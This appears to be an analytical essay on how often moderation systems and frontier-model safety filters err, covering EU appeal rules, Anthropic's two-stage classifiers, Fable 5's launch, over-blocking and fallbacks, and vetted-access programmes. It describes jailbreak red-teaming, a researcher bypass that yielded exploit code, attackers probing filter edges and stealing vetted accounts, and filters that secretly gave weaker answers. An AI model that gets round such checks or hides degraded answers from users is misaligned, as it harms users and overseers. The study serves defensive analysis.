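The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives people rights over individual moderation decisions. A platform that removes a post or restricts an account must tell the user why, including whether it used automated tools. On all but the smallest platforms, users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Users who are still unhappy can take the dispute to a certified body outside the company.

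The Act also has rules for the system as a whole. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) wants lawmakers to concentrate on rules of this kind. Platforms must publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rates. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must do so every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Meta moved its integrity reports to the same six-month schedule in 2026.

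The language breakdown could help test what Meta's staff told the Guardian, at least for European languages, because precision could be 91% globally but much lower in Maltese or Estonian.

Appeals are a poor substitute for such figures. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake, and users appeal 20 of the mistaken removals and 10 of the correct ones. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the platform restores 20 posts. It could report that it reversed 2% of its removals or that two-thirds of appeals succeeded, but 10% of its removals were mistaken. Meta recorded fewer appeals and fewer restored posts in early 2025, which fits its claim to have made fewer mistakes, but the same drop would also result from removing fewer posts.

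### Moderation that users choose for themselves

Masnick has long argued for giving users more control over moderation, and in 2024 he joined the board of Bluesky, a social network that does this. Since March 2024, anyone has been able to run a labelling service there. One service might label posts showing spiders for people who are afraid of them, and another might label accounts its operators consider transphobic. Users subscribe to the services they want and choose whether each label hides a post, puts a warning over it or does nothing. Bluesky's own moderation remains the default in its app, and users can't unsubscribe from it.

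A labelling service can therefore be much stricter than a default. Someone who strongly wants to avoid a certain kind of abuse may be happy for the service to hide ten harmless posts for each abusive one, and can unsubscribe if that becomes annoying. Subscribers can also decide for themselves on some of the disagreements that Masnick thinks no central rule can resolve.

But Masnick also warned in 2019 that users have neither the time nor the inclination to keep adjusting their settings. If he is right, most people will keep Bluesky's default settings, so those will still need a sensible balance of errors.

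The people whose posts get labels haven't chosen the service either. A mistaken label does them more harm as more people use the service, which is also true of mistaken entries on shared email blocklists.

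## How often do the safety filters on frontier models err?

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a filter for weapons questions on real traffic, and it flagged about one request in 2,000. Six months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that covered many more subjects and were triggered in up to one session in twenty. Over the rest of the year, it loosened some of those filters and tightened others. Anthropic explained most of the changes publicly, so Fable 5 provides an unusually detailed record of a company adjusting a safeguard that applies to all users.

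Most of the published figures count how often the filters step in. The evidence on how many harmful requests they miss is much thinner.

### A cheap check first, then a better one

Frontier models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents an extra defence that Anthropic uses mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules on what the model may help with, and generates training examples from it. For instance, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. In the first version, one classifier checked each request and another checked the answer.

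According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks in tests from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a cheaper system with two stages:

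1. A probe checks every exchange while the model is writing its answer. The probe is a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. The model has to compute them anyway, so the check costs almost nothing. In one example, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computing than a small separate model would.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, a small language model that reads the request and the answer together.
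3. The system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and stops the answer if the result is too high.

The researchers tested this on a month of real customer requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every million requests, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system flagged about 500.

The probe can have a low threshold because a false positive at the first stage only uses some extra computing. Users notice nothing unless both stages flag their harmless request. The drawback is that a harmful request gets through if either stage clears it. If the probe flagged 98% of harmful requests and the second stage caught 95% of those, the system would catch only about 93%.

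The filter is more likely to stop a long harmless answer by mistake, because one flag at any point cuts off the rest. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's score over neighbouring pieces of text, so that a single odd word couldn't trigger it, and heavily penalised confident false alarms during training.

### Did refusals really fall from 0.38% to 0.05%?

Both figures are correct, but the new design probably explains only a small part of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own build of the older design, along with two intermediate versions:

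| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts to find one | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, measured from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. The researchers had set the older design's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. That threshold, or a difference in traffic, may explain much of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%.

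The final system also refuses about 14 more requests in every 100,000 than the version without a probe, but it costs an eighth as much to run. Anthropic estimates that the extra computing adds about 1% to the cost of running one of its larger models, so the company can afford to check everything.

The 0.05% figure is a share of all requests, including harmful ones, but nearly all traffic is harmless, so it should be close to the false-positive rate. It is still an average, and the researchers noticed that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests, so a chemist may well face a higher rate than a novelist.

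### How much work does a jailbreak take?

Anthropic looked for misses by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It offered a bounty for getting detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a serious jailbreak if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, people found one serious jailbreak of the final system and no universal jailbreak, which would have worked on all eight questions.

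That is encouraging, but a single successful jailbreak is very little data. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Many attempts were presumably variations on each other, which makes the uncertainty larger.

The result also depends on who is attacking. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme found one with a lot of effort and automated tools.

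Red-teaming of this kind measures how much work a successful attack takes, not the false-negative rate. The 4.4% from the first version is closer to a false-negative rate, since it is the share of test attacks that got through. But someone who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 4.4% chance of success, has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. A single answer may not be much use to an attacker, which is a good reason to worry more about universal jailbreaks than about single misses.

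A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 got 74% of the questions right on a difficult science test, but only 32% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Counting these jailbreaks as complete failures of the filter would therefore exaggerate the harm somewhat, though Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

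### Fable 5 launches with strict filters

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to only a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5 had new filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model.

Anthropic said at launch that these filters were stricter than ideal. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, while Fable 5's filter caught most requests related to biology or chemistry. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

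The strict filter made biologists no worse off than such a delay would have, because during the delay they would have had no Fable 5 at all. This defence weakens with time, because once the delay would have ended, the fair comparison is with the better filter that Anthropic could have had by then.

Anthropic also used a fallback to make each false positive less harmful. When a filter flagged a request to Fable 5, the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it, and the user got a message about the switch. Fable 5 could also be set to refuse flagged requests, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

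Answering flagged requests with a weaker model instead of refusing them makes false positives less harmful, which lowers the best threshold for flagging. If a weaker answer is a tenth as bad as no answer, and missing a harmful request is far worse than either, the probability of harm that justifies flagging falls to about a tenth of what it was. A company that uses such a fallback can therefore reasonably flag many more harmless requests. But this assumes the weaker model gives malicious users little help. If Opus 4.8 could do most of what an attacker wanted, the fallback would inconvenience honest users and prevent little harm.

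### Who was in the 5%?

Anthropic said that Fable 5 fell back in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken flags and is measured per session instead of per request, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for the weapons filter. It is still an upper limit on the share of sessions in which the filters stepped in by mistake. It doesn't measure misses, because a session in which a filter missed something harmful counts as one with no fallback.

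It is also a poor guide to how often any particular user met the filter. Because most biology requests went to Opus 4.8, a biologist could have met the filter in nearly every working session, while a tax lawyer might never have met it. Security workers could also have met it often. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had not handled his routine work, such as the incident response and basic forensics that defenders do after an attack.

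The filters probably caused most such interruptions, because Anthropic found that the model itself very rarely refused harmless requests in its standard tests on sensitive subjects.

The launch tests for misses went well. A bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But single requests and known techniques are the easiest to stop, and the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

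### A filter that users couldn't see

According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5's filters also covered requests about building cutting-edge AI. The model gave deliberately weaker answers to these requests, and at first Anthropic did not show users when this was happening. After people protested, Anthropic admitted that hiding the filter had been the wrong tradeoff.

A reasonable argument for hiding a filter is that an attacker who learns which requests it blocks can change the wording and try again. Anthropic simulates this in one of its own tests, where an automated attacker finds out each time the filter blocks it and can then go back and try another approach, up to a limit of 400 calls.

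A false positive does more harm when the filter is hidden. A developer who doesn't know that a weaker model answered won't know to rephrase the question, use another company's model or complain, and may trust a bad answer or spend a day looking for a mistake in good code. Researchers who compare models would also get misleading results and might publish them.

Hiding a filter also harms its operator, because users can't report mistakes they don't notice. Gmail users can also miss a wrongly filtered email, but they can check their spam folder. Users of a hidden filter can't check, so they will rarely complain about false positives, however common these are. Anthropic's concession therefore seems right for a filter that covers everyone, though secrecy might still make sense for a few accounts that the company already has strong reason to suspect.

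### The suspension in June and the return in July

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to block foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

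The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model.

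If that is right, the miss did almost no harm, because the harm depends on how much the answer helps an attacker beyond what they could get elsewhere, and this answer added practically nothing. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the claim.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also said the classifier would flag more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

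The 99% does concern misses, but only for one technique. It doesn't measure how well the filter handles techniques that nobody has reported.

Some users thought the model had become less intelligent after its return. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the model was the same, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Users can therefore mistake a filter's errors for a weakness in the model even when the fallback is visible, especially when software sends the requests and nobody reads the notices.

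The episode also shows that a miss can hurt a company far more than it harms the public. By Anthropic's account, a nearly harmless miss took its best public model offline for almost three weeks. A company that expects this will set its filters more strictly than the danger to the public alone would justify. If regulators react strongly to misses and hardly at all to false positives, filters will block more harmless users.

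### What is a safety margin?

In the same post, Anthropic explains why it blocks requests that it believes are harmless. It sorts cybersecurity requests into bands, from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Building a chain of software exploits is clearly harmful, while finding vulnerabilities is ambiguous because both attackers and defenders do it. The filter blocks the harmful and ambiguous bands, plus a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model.

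Weighing the harm prevented against the time lost can justify such a margin. Suppose that one request in 10,000 within the margin is harmful, and that each fallback delays a harmless user by one minute. Blocking every request in the margin then wastes 9,999 minutes, or about 167 hours, for each harmful request it stops. That is worthwhile if the harmful request could help someone shut down a power grid, but not if it could only help them deface a website.

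However, the Amazon case suggests that misses within the margin often do little harm. If so, the margin matters more as protection against attackers. An attacker who can make a request look only slightly more innocent may get it past the edge of the filter, but will probably only get help with something harmless, because the dangerous requests are further from the edge. Anthropic says that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind.

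A stricter threshold works against attackers who only partly disguise their requests. But if an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole range of harmful tasks, the stricter threshold gives no protection and still blocks some harmless requests.

The margin could also keep growing. If a company treats every intrusion into the margin as a failure and extends the filter to cover it, people will find minor jailbreaks at the new edge too. To address this, Anthropic is developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores each jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Under such a scale, Amazon's finding should have scored low on the first criterion and needed a much smaller response.

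### Fewer biology fallbacks in August

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology filter for Fable 5 that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The previous filter had blocked almost all biology questions. With the new one, people could ask the model to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and health professionals could use it for more of their clinical work.

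The 85% improvement is for all of Anthropic's products combined. It varied between products, so users of some may have noticed a much smaller improvement.

Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples, rather than simply raising the threshold. These changes could reduce false positives without letting more harmful requests through.

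It is hard to tell from the 85% reduction whether it did so. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 10 of them on harmful requests. After the change there would be 150 fallbacks. If those included all 10 harmful requests, precision would have risen from 1% to about 7%. If they included only 5, precision would still have risen to about 3%, even though the filter now missed five more harmful requests a day. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is reassuring but doesn't give the share of harmful requests it catches.

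*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the filter still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. These requests, and those for molecular design, went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepted that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It is hard to do better by reading requests alone, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. For example, the scientists who developed the blood pressure drug captopril began by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

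Anthropic also uses "false positive" more narrowly than usual, to mean a flag on something the filter isn't supposed to cover. If the filter blocks a vaccine researcher's harmless question about growing a virus, Anthropic counts the filter as having worked as intended, though to the researcher the block is plainly a false positive. Anthropic's count could therefore fall to zero while the filter still turned away every virologist.

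### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again presented one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic launched it on 1 September and said the public version would interrupt people less. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1* adds that this figure is for sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

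Axios also mentions 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions. This probably refers to the August improvement rather than a second one, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the new models, says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Part of the drop in cybersecurity interventions comes from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version while defenders usually have the source. This rule is sensible because it separates the two groups fairly well without checking anyone's identity. But Fable 5 blocked some of the newly allowed requests on purpose, so the 60% drop isn't purely a reduction in mistakes.

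Anthropic's classifier produced more false positives in July than at the June launch, so a cut in false positives would look bigger if measured from July.

Kelly instead concludes from the 60% that customers must now do the screening that Anthropic has given up. That follows only if the interventions that disappeared were stopping something harmful. If nearly all of them were mistakes, customers have lost very little protection. The 60% figure doesn't show how many of them were mistakes.

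Anthropic reduced interventions but also widened the safety margin in cybersecurity, because the new model was better at attacks. Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98% of 250 trials against a version of the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed, compared with 52% for Opus 5. A miss by Fable 5.1's filter could therefore do more harm than a miss by Opus 5's, so the formula gives a lower threshold. Accordingly, Fable 5.1 blocks more harmless requests than Opus 5, although fewer than Fable 5 did at its launch.

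Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic can offer the model to everyone because it keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's expanded verification programmes.

### What do the filters cost in performance?

Since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, any consistent difference between their scores must come from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos. According to paddo, Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the cybersecurity filters caused the gap, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

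The gap also gives a rough lower bound on how often the filter flagged a task. A flagged task lowers the score only if Mythos 5.1 would have solved it and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, didn't. So, ignoring random variation, the filter must have flagged at least 5.1% of the tasks. If Opus 4.8 solved half of the flagged tasks that Mythos 5.1 would have solved, the filter must have flagged at least 10%.

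That is a high rate for harmless work, but command-line tasks are hard to judge because many of them involve networks, permissions and system files, as cyberattacks do. Filtering would barely change a model's score on editing essays. The 5.1 points are a good measure of how much filtering hinders people who do this kind of engineering, but not of how much it hinders users in general.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety filters' interventions. If customers move to a model with weaker filters, a strict filter provides less protection than its error rates suggest.

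The benchmark score doesn't measure every drawback of a fallback. paddo notes that in the system card's attack tests, every successful attack happened while the fallback model was running. A wrongly flagged request can therefore go to a model that is easier to attack as well as less capable. This matters most for agents that read web pages and emails, where attackers can hide instructions.

### How many harmful requests do the filters miss?

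The best published evidence on Fable 5.1 is a test of recall, the share of harmful examples that the filter flags (one minus the false-negative rate). According to the system card, Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, which means they caught essentially all of the harmful examples. Anthropic didn't report separate results for Fable 5.1's skill at cyberattacks because the filters triggered consistently in all of its cyber evaluations, so Fable 5.1 was in effect Opus 4.8 on those tasks.

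So Anthropic reduced false positives while still blocking obviously harmful requests. But requests in a collection of examples are much easier to catch than those from an attacker who adapts to the filter, so Anthropic tests for jailbreaks separately. It doesn't expect the filters to be perfect, but it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, meaning one that is easy to find and use, works widely and greatly increases an attacker's abilities.

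Anthropic's test traffic may also leave out some of the filter's errors. To compare how its models handle searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic used real conversations that its own monitoring probes had picked out, and a language model judged which were malicious. If the filter and the probes miss the same kinds of request, those requests will never appear in the test. Google had this problem in 2009 when it checked its phishing classifier against its own blocklist. The language model that labels the examples may also miss some of the malicious requests that the filter misses.

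Two tests in the system card together show the usual trade-off between models. In one, Claude Sonnet 5's filter blocked harmless defensive coding less often than Fable 5.1's. In the other, it did not catch every malicious search in compiled programs. The more lenient filter may still be appropriate for Sonnet 5 if the model is less capable of turning what it finds into an attack.

### How do OpenAI's and Google's filters compare?

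If Google's Gemini filters and Fable 5's had the same false-positive rate, Gemini's false positives would do more harm, because a blocked Gemini request returns only an error code, while a blocked Fable 5 request normally gets an answer from a weaker model. A ranking of companies by error rate alone would not reflect this difference.

OpenAI's published design is closer to Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 description of a two-stage filter. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier, which takes more compute, checks only the conversations that are. The first stage of Anthropic's weapons filter looked for signs of a jailbreak, but its newer filter for Fable 5.1 starts by sorting by topic, as OpenAI's does, and picks out everything related to cybersecurity.

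Descriptions like these can't be turned into error rates, but they do show who is likely to be affected by the errors. When the first stage selects by topic, people who never discuss the topic are almost safe from false positives, while nearly everything specialists write goes on to the second stage. Suppose 2% of harmless requests are about biology, and the second stage wrongly flags 1% of those. The false-positive rate for the whole service is then 0.02%, but for a biologist who asks only about biology it is 1%, fifty times as high.

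## What changes when vetted users can have a different filter?

A company can check who that biologist is and then apply a looser filter, which spares them most of the false positives. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this through trusted access programmes, mainly for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

In security software, people who opt in usually get a stricter setting than the default, such as Chrome's Enhanced Protection or the most aggressive email blocklists, whereas opting in with AI models usually means fewer blocks.

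The need to vet users depends mostly on who a different filter could harm. Someone who installs an aggressive phishing blocker puts up with most of the false alarms themselves, so nobody needs to check their identity first. But a user who benefits from a model without its cybersecurity filter could also use it to break into a hospital's network and harm the hospital, so the company has a reason to ask who they are.

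### A calculation with Bayes' rule

Suppose 1,050 people ask a model in one month to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software vulnerability. Fifty are attackers and 1,000 are honest security workers. Their requests look the same, so a filter that reads only the request has to treat them all alike. The probability that any one of them is an attacker is 50 out of 1,050, or about 4.8%.

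Now suppose they all apply for trusted access, and the company approves 90% of the honest applicants but only 2% of the attackers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of facing an attacker by the ratio of those two rates:

1/20 × 0.02/0.90 = 1/900.

One attacker and 900 honest people now have access, so the probability that the request is harmful is about 0.11%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive, the filter should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. It should therefore block the request from the general public but allow it from an approved user, even if the wording is identical.

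Vetting can also raise that 1% threshold. Blocking a professional who is trying to fix a real system probably does more harm than blocking a curious amateur. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 9%. A company that knows a user's name and employer can also close the account and go to the police, which should deter some attackers and limit the damage from others. If this halves the expected harm from a miss, the threshold rises again, to about 17%.

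But some misses would be so harmful that vetting isn't enough. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the original threshold would be about 0.01%, so a 0.11% chance of facing an attacker would be too high. This is a good reason to keep blocking help with biological weapons, whoever asks.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the company approves only 2% of attackers. If it approved one in five, 10 of the 910 approved users would be attackers. That is about 1.1%, which is above the 1% threshold, so the filter should keep blocking everyone. Companies can't easily measure this rate, because an attacker who passes the checks looks like everyone else who passed.

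### Anthropic's programmes

In April 2026, only about 40 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). They joined through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure the most critical software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports an initial group of about 50 and says those added in June included power, water and healthcare companies. A separate scheme gave vetted security teams looser filters on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models.

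Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that security teams could now apply for one of three levels of access. The default models "block most cyber work", though anyone can still use them to review code, patch known problems and sort through security alerts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the current guide for applicants, sets out the tiers:

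| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether a vulnerability is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Breaking into systems with the owner's permission, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
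| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include the Mythos models. An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its registration details and confirms that it has certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these controls include background checks and company-controlled devices. Most Red Team Access applicants also need evidence of their work, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

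No tier permits mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference or attacks that cause physical damage. The biology filter also stays in place, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter some false positives.

Most of the participation figures are for Glasswing, whose members are moving into the Specialized tier. By early June Anthropic had given access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

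Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That suggests the work is very valuable, which supports a higher threshold for these users. But the partners also had a stronger model than the public did, so the number doesn't show how much the looser filter contributed. Vulnerabilities still have to be fixed after they are found, and Anthropic (2026) admits that the project has not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

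The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Participants can ask Mythos the research questions that Fable passes to an Opus model. Safeguards outside the life sciences stay the same. Only American organisations could then use Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic was working with the government to admit others. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life sciences researchers to apply.

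Most people lose little by staying with the default filters. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2, the same model with the public filters, scored 74.6%.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI also started with a limited group but soon let in many more people. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, reported in April that its Trusted Access for Cyber programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Adults can apply for Daybreak Blue as individuals, while Daybreak Red is for organisations, apart from a few exceptions. OpenAI lists which models each tier loosens:

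| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models | Standard filter | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard filter | Standard filter, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard filter | Standard filter | Fewer refusals |
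| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI requires more vetting before it loosens the filter on a stronger model, because a harmful request that gets past the filter can then do more damage. But an independent researcher with Blue therefore gets fewer refusals only on older models, whereas one with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2.

For businesses, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an identity check by the verification company Persona, after which OpenAI checks whether the applicant is eligible and suitable. Approval has no effect until an administrator enables access, and in the Codex coding app the user then has to switch on a setting that is off by default. This design is sensible because even a security specialist spends much of the day on work that the standard filter allows. Some safeguards still apply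 even with Red, and OpenAI prohibits testing any system without its owner's permission.

OpenAI's biology programmes are for organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and to describe research that fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching. The terms cover controls against misuse by staff. Customers must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms.

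OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* serves selected institutions that already have a service agreement. The programme's models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block help with weapons. Organisations also need approval to build GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model, into their own software, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind*. OpenAI gives no participation figures for any of these biology programmes.

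Google lets any developer adjust some of Gemini's filters without vetting, but not the built-in ones for cyberattacks and weapons.

### Who gets left out?

Vetting is itself a classifier with false positives. The imaginary company above turned away 100 honest applicants, and the strict filter will apply to every request they make.

Applicants have complained about this. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, OpenAI's support staff told a rejected user that they couldn't override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. The user who started *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* had been using Blue for more than a month, lost access because of a technical fault, and then failed the new check. OpenAI apologised for an error that forced some users to verify again, but warned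 that reapplying might not restore their access.

A few forum posts can't show how common such mistakes are, and OpenAI may have been right to reject some of these people. But someone who gets neither a reason nor an appeal has no way to correct a mistake. Anthropic, by contrast, lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which also helps attackers a little. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who applied ten times would have about an 18% chance of getting in. In practice, a company should notice someone who keeps applying, so allowing a second attempt seems well worth the risk.

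Both companies limit individuals to the lower tier, so an independent researcher who tests systems for a living can't get the higher one. Small testing firms can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access if they have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers and can show recent work.

Foreign applicants also face obstacles they can't control. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an organisation's legal environment, and whether someone could divert its access or force it to hand access over. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are real risks, but an honest researcher can't change their country's laws. Because the US government has a role in the highest tier, a foreign electricity company may also need the approval of a government it has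 no say in.

Axios called the two companies "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with the best model has an advantage over a rival without it, and companies that sell AI decide which firm gets it. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract can't guarantee access, which rules out the crudest form of favouritism but doesn't help a firm that is too small to attract attention.

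The companies' best reply is that people can benefit from a powerful model without being able to direct it. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free security scans by its strongest models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* adds $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised access to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and infrastructure operators. In biology, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive work. A volunteer who maintains popular software may be happy with a list of vulnerabilities and suggested patches, but a researcher who wants to investigate a new kind of attack still needs to put their own questions to the model.

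### Stolen accounts and insiders

An attacker who can't pass the checks can try to steal an account from someone who has passed them. In the earlier example, the company had approved 900 honest people and one attacker. If attackers stole nine of the 900 honest users' accounts, they would control ten of the 901 approved accounts, or about 1.1%. That is the same share as if the vetting had let through one attacker in five, so account security matters as much as the initial checks.

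Both companies seem to have recognised this. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting API keys from these users and require a login method that resists phishing. OpenAI told individual Daybreak users to set up a physical security key by 1 September. The seat limits on Anthropic's higher tiers discourage sharing, since an organisation on the Claude developer platform that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

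These measures are less effective against an employee who is authorised to log in. Background checks may help, but mostly against people who have been caught before. OpenAI's biology terms call for a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme.

It also helps to be able to act against one person instead of a whole organisation. OpenAI lets developers attach a coded identifier to each of their users, so that it can block one person who seems to be seeking dangerous biological or chemical information without affecting anyone else's access. OpenAI may first delay that user's answers while it runs more checks. The delay is mild, but OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an identifier, which is a serious flaw when it has blocked someone by mistake.

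### When the customer reviews the flags

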